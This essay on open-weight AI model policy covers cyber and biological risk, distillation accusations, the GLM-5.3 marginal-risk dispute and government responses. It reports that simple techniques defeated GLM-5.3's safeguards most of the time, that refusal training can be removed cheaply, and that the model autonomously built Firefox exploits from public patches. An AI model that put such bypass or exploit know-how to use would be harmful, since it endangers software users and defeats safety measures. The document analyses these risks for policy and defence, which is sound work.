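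Software also gives defenders an advantage that they lack in many other fields. Once someone finds a flaw, the developer can send a fix to every user, and attackers can no longer exploit that flaw once users install the fix, however good their model is. Wide access to the models could therefore make software safer over time if enough people use them to find and fix flaws.

Amodei thinks it "at least as likely" that broad access will help attackers more, but he does not develop the point for software. The best argument for his doubt is that an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find many and then get people to install the repairs. Attackers can use the new model immediately, but a hospital with old equipment may take months to install repairs or may be unable to install them at all.

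The delay between closed and open models is therefore important. Lambert strongly supports open models, and Interconnects later signed the letter, but he thinks it safest for the best models to be available in a controlled, closed form several months before similar open ones. He expects that releasing the weights of Claude Mythos in July would have done relatively minor harm, but says an open-weight model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks. Open-weight models still trail closed ones by several months in hacking, so for now much of the disagreement about software is over whether defenders can make good use of that time.

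A useful study would compare realistic policies, because AI would still exist without open weights. Researchers could set up identical copies of a network with hidden flaws and assign teams to attack or defend them. In one version, both sides would use a new open-weight model. In another, the attackers would have an older open-weight model and the defenders a closed one with its usual guardrails. In a third, vetted defenders would get a closed model without those guardrails several months before the attackers got a comparable open one.

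The main measure should be how many systems the attackers enter before the defenders install a patch. Counting the flaws each side finds would overstate the defenders' success if they find flaws faster than they fix them. Researchers could also compare how long real organisations took to fix flaws, and how soon attacks began, before and after the release of a model such as Kimi K3. This would show what happens outside a laboratory, but it would be hard to separate the effect of one open-weight model from that of the closed models in use at the same time.

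### Biology, where defence can take years

Amodei's best argument is that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. A better model might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and distribute the doses, so it could not protect everyone at once as a software update can.

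The signatories do not directly answer this. They discuss attackers and defenders only in cybersecurity and do not mention biological weapons. A rule that makes sense for software could therefore be wrong for biology, even for the same model.

Scott Alexander gives a reason for waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He notes that most bioterrorists have been very ineffective. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so a small attack would probably come first and prompt governments to act. He accepts that attacks may be so rare, and AI may improve so fast, that no warning comes in time. But he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking will probably alarm governments anyway.

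Another problem with waiting is that a ban after the first attack would apply to new releases but leave the model used in that attack available to anyone with a copy. Repairing software can make an old model less useful to attackers, but a biological defence takes years to build, and an attacker could keep using the model during that time. This is a good reason to test models for dangerous biological abilities before release, though it doesn't show that any current open-weight model has them.

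Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people with limited laboratory training to work with the internet alone, with existing open-weight models, or with a new model whose refusals the researchers had removed. The participants would attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as making a dangerous virus. If the group using the new model succeeded much more often than the others, releasing that model would add risk. Such measurements are hard to interpret, as the later dispute over Z.ai's GLM-5.3 illustrates.

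Amodei says pre-release testing should settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Testing a model can show how much it helps an attacker but not how long it takes to expand a vaccine factory, so defence needs a separate study. Health agencies and manufacturers could rehearse their response to an unfamiliar virus and record how long it takes to detect the virus, develop tests, and produce and deliver a vaccine. Repeating the exercise with AI tools would show which steps the tools shorten.

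### When is distillation theft?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* reports that Anthropic later similarly accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over six weeks.

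The Alibaba figures average only about 27 exchanges per account per day. An account with that volume may look like a busy customer, which would help explain why detection is difficult. According to PPC Land, Amodei concedes that Anthropic can often identify such accounts only after much of the distillation has happened. He therefore does not think one company can solve the problem alone and wants governments to act.

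The letter defends distillation as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology, but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. Huxiu's critique points out that the signatories do not say where the boundary lies. Kratsios offers a rough boundary. According to CyberScoop, he supports distillation that creates smaller, more efficient models and objects to covert, industrial-scale distillation aimed at stealing American technology. Using fake accounts is fairly easy to condemn under this test, but a company that openly pays for access, breaks the provider's terms and trains a competing model is harder to classify.

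Masnick rejects the comparison with theft and describes distillation as learning from someone else's results. He also finds the complaint hard to accept from Anthropic, which trained its models on other people's work. Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. A past wrong does not excuse fake accounts, but a rule that protects an AI company's outputs and not an author's books would need a good justification.

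The facts about Kimi K3 are also disputed. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that Moonshot had distilled Fable. Masnick doubts the timing, since Fable 5 had been out only briefly and was offline for part of that time. Lambert infers from K3's quality that distillation contributed little, if anything. China's Ministry of Commerce says in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusation lacks evidence. It also claims, without providing evidence, that many American companies distil Chinese models.

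Comparing weights can't settle the matter, so an independent investigator would need Anthropic's account records and Moonshot's training data. A controlled experiment could answer the broader question of how much distillation helps. Researchers would train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one partly on a stronger model's outputs, and compare the results. A large difference would strengthen Amodei's argument that distillation weakens chip controls, while a small one would mean that restricting distillation would do little to slow Chinese developers.

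### Who gains from each position

Critics say Anthropic uses safety arguments to protect its business. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, wrote that the leading closed labs want the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Lambert explains that cheap open-weight models threaten these companies' profits because customers with a good alternative won't pay as much. According to The Decoder's summary of *New York Times* reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals while planning to sell shares to the public. An anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months, but Axios does not name those labs. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever advocated a ban. He acknowledges that one would shield American AI companies from competition but says this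 has never been his goal.

The signatories have interests too. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and may need new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit, which builds coding tools on other companies' models, benefits from lower prices. Huxiu adds in its critique that the list of names overstates the number of independent signatories. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group, signed alongside Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the two investors that led its creation.

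OpenAI's position is harder to determine. Days before it signed, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have signed because it fears government control over which models companies can offer. OpenAI also publishes open-weight models, so its interests are mixed.

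A financial motive is a reason to check a company's claims, but it does not make them false. Nvidia may be right that defenders need open-weight models even though it would sell more chips, and Anthropic may be right about pandemic viruses even though testing could delay its competitors. Lambert wants governments and other independent bodies to develop their own ability to evaluate models because, he argues, developers have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do and their competitors have one to exaggerate the risks.

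## Measuring the added risk of a release: the dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026, about a month after the industry letter. Anthropic soon warned that the model had significantly increased what attackers could do, and a prominent supporter of open models answered that little seemed to have changed. They disagreed about GLM-5.3's marginal risk. The usual method for assessing marginal risk dates from early 2024 and leaves its users with an important choice about what to compare the model with.

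### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted threat modelling, a computer security practice in which analysts describe an attack in detail before judging how serious it is. One of their two worked examples was using AI to search software for flaws.

| Step | What to establish | Their answer in 2024 for automated flaw-finding |
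|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers |
| 2. Existing risk | What these people can do without open models | A good deal, since automated tools for finding flaws are old |
| 3. Existing defences | What already protects people | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' use of the same tools |
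| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add to this | No known case of attackers using them successfully |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether defenders can adapt | Probably, because AI helps them too |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They found a considerable marginal risk in their other example, sexual images of real people made without consent. Anyone could retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, people were already doing it, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop.

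They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had added to the risk, though this doesn't make them wrong. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, gives the example of an MIT study that looked at what people could learn about biological weapons from language models but didn't compare this with what they could find online. When RAND and OpenAI made the comparison, participants with a language model did not do significantly better than participants with only the internet. Those were early models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

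The idea spread quickly. Basdevant and colleagues repeated the six steps within months, the Bellagio group told developers to weigh marginal risk, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines later used it when deciding on their own releases. This is probably partly because supporters of open models only have to show that a release adds little risk, not that it is harmless, while critics can demand evidence for that claim, and nobody has to say beforehand how much added risk is too much. The 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which have long supported open models, but critics of particular releases also use the method.

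Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method was not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, and it offers no way to weigh added risk against added benefit. Some benefits are hard to compare with a hacking score. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article on the GLM-5.3 dispute, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

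### How far behind open models were in July

For hacking, the second step requires measuring what attackers can already download. AISI published such a measurement in July 2026, a few weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It tested the two leading open-weight models of the time, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models that did equally well. The lag is the time between the release of the closed model and the release of the open-weight model that matched it.

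The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen suited technical people with little knowledge of security, and eight required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

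In the second test, the models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The whole attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

AISI's "4 to 7 months" therefore combines the results of two kinds of test and is not a statistical margin of error. The true uncertainty is probably wider. AISI puts less trust in the network result because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But nobody was defending the networks, which makes every model look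 more dangerous than it would be against a well-protected company.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which helps only if they have access to the best closed models and their fixes reach users in time. AISI also warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made in April by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose gains in hacking ability were among the largest AISI had recorded. GLM-5.3 provided the first evidence on whether they would.

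### What Z.ai released

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that these tasks included security tasks chosen to make the model better at finding flaws.

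Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. The two models scored about the same at finding flaws, but GLM-5.3 did much worse at building attacks. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Given six hours for a set of attack-building tasks, GLM-5.3 finished 130 and Mythos 5 finished 247.

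Z.ai's main defence of the release is that it was staged. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, security partners evaluated the model for two weeks before the company published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety reasons. Concordia is not a neutral source, since it wrote a risk framework with Z.ai.

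According to the same article, Z.ai had added systems that screen risky requests, a monitor that watches the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights, so the other two safeguards protect only Z.ai's own service.

### Anthropic's report

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on September 29, reports the company's own tests. It finds that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques for getting round its safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards give attackers considerably more hacking ability, though they accept that defenders can benefit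 from the model too.

The claim about ability has outside support. Fasano and colleagues cite a finding by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The bypass rates are harder to interpret, since well-equipped attackers can train away even good refusals. Better refusals would have slowed down only people who can write a misleading prompt but can't retrain a model with 320 billion parameters. By emphasizing lax safeguards, the report may therefore overstate how much Z.ai could have achieved by improving them.

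In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in May that the company worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into attack components and combine these into a complete attack. GLM-5.3 was furthest behind Mythos 5 in this skill, but this weaker half of its results still deserves a close look. The model had clearly acquired some of the skill, and an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the target.

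### Compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues allow more than one baseline for the fourth step, including hypothetical ones, such as offering the same model only through an API. The assessment of GLM-5.3's added risk depends on which baseline is used.

| Baseline | What GLM-5.3's public weights add |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from June | More hacking ability for everyone, including attackers |
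| GPT-5.5, which anyone could use through OpenAI | Probably little new ability, but no provider that can screen requests or ban users |
| Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use | Less skill at building attacks, but open to all |
| GLM-5.3 offered only through Z.ai's service | Private use that nobody can monitor, and copies that nobody can withdraw |

The increase looks large against the first baseline, since CAISI had found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6 and well behind the strongest closed American models. It looks smaller against the second. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, had equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. But GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, so comparing scores leaves out much of what an attacker gains from open weights.

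The last row complicates Anthropic's argument. If simple tricks defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time, and work equally well on Z.ai's own service, then keeping the weights private would have prevented less misuse than expected. The problem would lie more in the model and its safeguards than in releasing the weights. With private weights, Z.ai could still have banned accounts and repaired the safeguards later, though how much this would have helped depends on how well the company monitors its users.

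Z.ai's remark that every gain came from post-training also complicates the first baseline. If that is right, the model underlying GLM-5.3 had been public since June, and another group with enough money and skill could have done similar training. In that case, the marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.2 was larger than its test scores indicated, because it included what others could build on the model. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow, and they want developers to set conditions that trigger a new evaluation.

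### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI has published the most informative test of GLM-5.3 since Anthropic's report. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the patch gap, the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public code before it ships them. It describes them as ordinary improvements (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026), but a skilled reader can still work out which changes repair a security flaw and what the flaw was.

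Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that version's release. It told the model to look for fixes that users did not have yet, and then did not intervene. The model had to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each.

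Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site. Firefox runs web pages in an isolated process, so besides reading the fixes, the model had to rediscover the same unpublished flaw each time and use it to break out of that process. All six successes relied on this flaw, so they are not independent results. Mozilla closed it on October 27, after Epoch had reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch had spent about $100,000.

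This experiment supports Anthropic's claim about what the model can do and shows how much it costs. Measuring the marginal risk would require running the same experiment with GLM-5.2 and with closed models whose safeguards were on. If GLM-5.2 could do it for $3,000, the release of GLM-5.3 added little to this particular threat, but it added a great deal if GLM-5.2 failed no matter how much was spent.

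### Did anything happen?

Nathan Lambert had judged the risk by what happened after the release. In early October he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was little evidence of much change. He wrote that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, "it seems like the world would have been more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but no sudden change in the level of danger.

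A wave of serious software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote on October 30 that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and that some people in AI safety had described the coming instability reasonably. He did not accept that the Firefox result pointed to disaster, because an attacker with such an exploit must still get people to visit the page and then make use of what it steals.

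October's quiet start is not good evidence about GLM-5.3, because victims may take more than a month to discover an attack. The wave of disclosed flaws at the end of the month is not good evidence either, because it partly reflects defenders finding flaws before attackers did. Lists of incidents mix very different things. The one that Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) compiled at the end of November, in *Cybersecurity Monday*, includes a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and several data breaches, but also a halt to air traffic caused by a router upgrade. To count any of these against the release, one would need to know that the attackers used GLM-5.3 and could not have carried out the attack with other tools.

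There is also some doubt about how far GLM-5.3 had caught up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release puts it somewhat below Mythos Preview, while counting back from the October estimate makes the two about equal. If GLM-5.3 is below, Lambert's test of what an open-weight Mythos would have done has not quite taken place.

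### How small increases add up

If GLM-5.3 had added only a little risk, the marginal risk method would have favoured its release, and the next developer could then have counted GLM-5.3 among the existing technologies against which it compared its own model. This is the "moving target" that Özcan and colleagues objected to in OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss.

Small increases in risk compound. If the yearly risk of some kind of attack starts at *R* and each release raises it by 5% over the level before, the risk after *n* releases is *R* × 1.05ⁿ. It is 28% higher than at the start after five releases, 63% higher after ten, and 165% higher after twenty, even though each release would have passed a rule that allowed increases of up to 5%. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out between June and November 2026, so ten strong releases could take about a year.

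The sum leaves out improvements in defences. If each release raises the risk by 5% and better defences cut it by 5% before the next, each round multiplies the risk by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, and after ten rounds it is about 2% lower than at the start. The compounding is dangerous only where defences improve too slowly to offset the risk added by each release. That may be the case for old hospital equipment but not for web browsers, so a single figure for "cyber risk" could hide the areas where compounding matters.

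Small increases are also very hard to detect. Suppose 20% of people using existing models complete an attack on a test network, and with the new model the true figure is 21%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group. No developer will run a trial that large. Developers will run small ones, find no significant difference, and may then describe the marginal risk as negligible. If ten releases in a row each raised the success rate by the same proportion, it would reach almost 33%, and a comparison with the original 20% would need only about 190 people per group.

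### Possible repairs

That calculation is a reason to use a fixed baseline. Developers would compare each new model with the models available on some agreed date, as well as with the latest ones. Open weights make this easier, because the old models remain available and testers can rerun them under the same conditions. With a limit of 30% above the fixed baseline, the first five releases in the example would pass and the sixth would fail.

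The developer of the sixth model would object, with some reason, that its model added no more risk than the others. A shared allowance also favours whoever publishes first. Governments or developers would have to agree on how to divide the allowance and update the baseline as defences improve, without letting it drift upwards again.

An absolute limit avoids the problem of dividing an allowance. It would apply to what a model can do after the best available attempt to retrain it, regardless of what other models are available. For example, the limit might be that no public model lets a person with moderate programming skill take over a standard test network in more than one attempt in ten. Its weakness is that if one developer ignores it, everyone else gives up the benefits of a release while attackers use the model that is already out. Such limits work best for abilities that no open-weight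 model has yet, which may no longer be true of hacking.

Tse and colleagues recommend a more modest remedy, repeated evaluation. It can't undo a release, but it would show how much the risk from models already in circulation had risen since their release, and therefore whether the next developer was using an outdated baseline.

It seems best to keep the existing comparison with the latest models and add one with a fixed baseline. The existing comparison shows whether holding back a given model would do any good, while the fixed baseline would show whether the total risk is still tolerable. No single developer can be held responsible for that total, and few have a reason to measure it.

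### The missing data

Anthropic's conclusion is about malicious actors, so the most important evidence for testing it would be records of real misuse. Kapoor and colleagues lacked such records in 2024, when criminals advertised AI hacking tools and nobody could tell whether the tools used open models. Companies that host GLM-5.3 for customers could report the abuse they detect, and the specialists who clean up after attacks sometimes recover the attackers' software and instructions. Both sources would miss careful attackers with private copies of the model, but they could show whether ordinary criminals had switched to it after August and what they had used before.

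People who think that open models help defence need to count the flaws that defenders fixed with an open-weight model and could not have fixed with a closed one, because the closed model was too expensive, refused the task or could not be used on confidential code. Without that count, the evidence that open models help defenders is as anecdotal as the evidence that they cause harm.

Trials with human users would help to settle the choice of baseline. Researchers could randomly assign people with moderate programming skill to GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or a safeguarded closed model, and count how many complete a whole attack on a test network, including the parts that Lambert says come after the exploit. Comparing the GLM-5.3 group with each of the other two would measure the added risk against both baselines. Epoch's experiment tested the model working alone, so it doesn't show how much the model helps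 a person who would otherwise have given up.

Both sides need to know how fast users install fixes. The relevant dates are when someone finds the flaw, when the fix appears in public code, when the maker ships it and when users install it. GLM-5.3 needed 12 to 48 hours to build its Firefox attacks, so attackers have time to exploit a flaw if its fix is public for longer than that before it reaches users. Epoch advises software makers to shorten this period and to avoid publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. Makers already know when their own fixes become public and when they ship, so patching speed would probably be the easiest of these data to collect.

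## What governments want to know and what they have done

Governments could collect much of the evidence missing from the GLM-5.3 dispute, because they can ask companies for records, investigate real attacks and sometimes require tests by law. The United States drew up a plan for collecting such evidence in 2024 and has carried out parts of it. Britain has focused on research and testing, the European Union on legal duties for developers, and China on who may send weights abroad.

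### The American monitoring plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024 and advised against restricting the weights of models then available (NTIA, 2024). NTIA's *Recommendations* leave open whether later models might need restrictions, and add that a ban would make it harder to gather the evidence needed to decide.

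The plan is to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act when a threshold is crossed. For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would choose an early indicator, a threshold and possible responses in advance. Closed models are a useful indicator because open-weight models tend to reach the same abilities later. NTIA calls this delay the "policymaking runway". A restriction works best during the runway, before any open-weight model has the ability in question.

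Suppose the risk is automated attacks on company networks. The indicator could be how often the best closed model takes over a test network, and the threshold could be one attempt in five. Once a closed model reached that threshold, officials would have a few months to help hospitals and utilities repair their systems and to decide whether the next open release needed a restriction. Claude Mythos Preview was a warning of this kind in April 2026. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to it in hacking ability, in late August, which left about four months to prepare.

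NTIA said the government should act only if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. Possible responses include requiring a license before release, allowing only hosted access, and measures that do not restrict the weights, such as controls on dangerous physical materials. The agency expected a rule based on what a model can do, such as evading human control, to face fewer legal challenges than one based on what the model expresses, because American law protects speech.

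It did not set the thresholds itself, and it warned against relying on a model's size. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks, but only Llama 2 was large enough to meet the executive order's definition of a powerful model.

### How much of the plan exists

NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had also required some developers to report test results. The testing work continued at CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute.

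| What NTIA proposed | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests of leading closed models as an early warning | CAISI tests closed American models alongside open-weight ones |
| Estimates of how long open models take to catch up | AISI and Epoch AI publish them, but neither is part of the US government |
| Criteria for which models need testing before their weights go public | The voluntary federal review apparently excluded open-weight models in August |
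| Published results of such tests | CAISI and AISI published results for Kimi K3 before its weights came out |
| Thresholds linked to planned responses | CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 compare models with each other, not with a trigger for action |

The link between evidence and action is therefore the weakest part. An episode in June 2026 shows why that link matters, although it involved closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

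Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described this in July as the first American export control on an AI model instead of the chips that train it. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, says the department acted because of the models' hacking abilities and later removed the controls. A threshold published in advance would have given Anthropic time to prepare nationality checks or argue that the threshold was wrong. For an open-weight model, the department would have had to act before the developer released the weights.

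### From monitoring to promotion

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, left the decision to release a model's weights to its developer and told the government to create a supportive environment for open models. The strategic reason was that open models could become global standards in business and research. NTIA, which had designed the monitoring plan, was to bring companies together to encourage smaller businesses to use open models. Promotion now took priority over monitoring, but monitoring did not end, since the Action Plan also gave CAISI the job of testing advanced models for national security risks.

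A year later most of the models available to promote were Chinese. The July industry letter had responded to proposals to restrict these models, but the proposals had produced no ban by mid-October. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reported that the government had not put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations, and had no comprehensive new policy on distillation. Zhou describes narrower measures instead: limits on what the government buys, support for American open models, and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning harder to extract by stopping users from editing a conversation's history.

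The administration's next major step, in November, was a set of new rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting computing power overseas that they could not import. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as protecting "America's lead in the AI race".

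This could affect the supply of open-weight models more than a ban on using them would. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. The rule would slow harmless and dangerous releases equally, because it does not depend on a model's capabilities.

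The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) is a set of voluntary, company-level commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Several of them publish open weights, so their auditors could examine how they decide on a release. But having an auditor does not determine which weights a company should publish, and none of the six companies is Chinese.

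### What Britain's institute chose to work on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more specific about methods. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, written after several powerful releases in the summer of 2025, covers eleven techniques, from training-data curation to keeping a dangerous model's weights private. AISI's technical staff rated the techniques by their best guess and named training-data curation and full-access audits as among the most important. Curation makes a release less dangerous. A full-access audit measures how dangerous the release is by giving the auditor the weights and letting them retrain the model, as an attacker would.

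The choice of data curation is based partly on the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, in which AISI took part. AISI's July comparison of hacking abilities tested models under equal conditions, which is good for measuring a lag. The kind of audit AISI recommends pushes one model as far as possible, which is better for deciding whether to release that model.

Casper and colleagues set out technical problems in tracing models. AISI emphasises adoption, and thinks the main obstacle is probably getting the platforms that distribute models to build in tracing tools. It compares tracing with fingerprinting, which helps the police even though criminals can wear gloves. If AISI is right, a moderately good method that Hugging Face used would be more useful than an excellent one it didn't use.

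AISI also suggests releasing a safer version after withdrawing a harmful model, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. Ordinary users should move to the better model, but an attacker who needs the ability the developer removed has no reason to switch.

Publishing methods and results is also the main way AISI can influence a developer. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Britain had no legal framework aimed at open-weight advanced AI, though they expected a bill. AISI's account lists withholding weights as a strong defence, but it does not set a test result at which a developer should withhold them.

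### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts some open releases from some of the duties it places on all providers of general-purpose models. Providers normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. They are exempt from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and share it, and publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

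To qualify, developers therefore need a suitable licence as well as published weights. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out, for example, licences that allow only non-commercial use or require separate permission once a product has many users. RedMonk had found that half of the 40 prominent models it examined had licences restricting use, so some of their developers may not qualify.

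A model loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens.

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the training-compute threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1/400 of that compute.

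A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computing used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as its test results and number of users. The provider of a designated model must evaluate it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

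The presumption's advantage is that no one has to prove a model is dangerous. But it depends on how much computing went into training, which outsiders can't determine from the weights. The weights show how many parameters a model has but not how long the developer trained it. Computing is also only a rough guide to danger, as GLM-5.3's gains without a new base model suggest. NTIA also pointed out in 2024 that some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters, far fewer than the language models that worried legislators.

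Some of the duties are hard to apply to open weights because a developer can't monitor private copies. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges this. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

The Commission's guidelines also leave a gap after release. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only after using more than a third as much computing as the original training took. Removing a model's safety training takes far less. The threshold spares small businesses that adapt a model for ordinary purposes, but people who strip out safeguards rarely acquire a provider's duties either, so other laws would have to deal with what they do next.

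### China's control over exports

Since DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, observers have predicted that Beijing would force Chinese AI to become more closed. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases continued.

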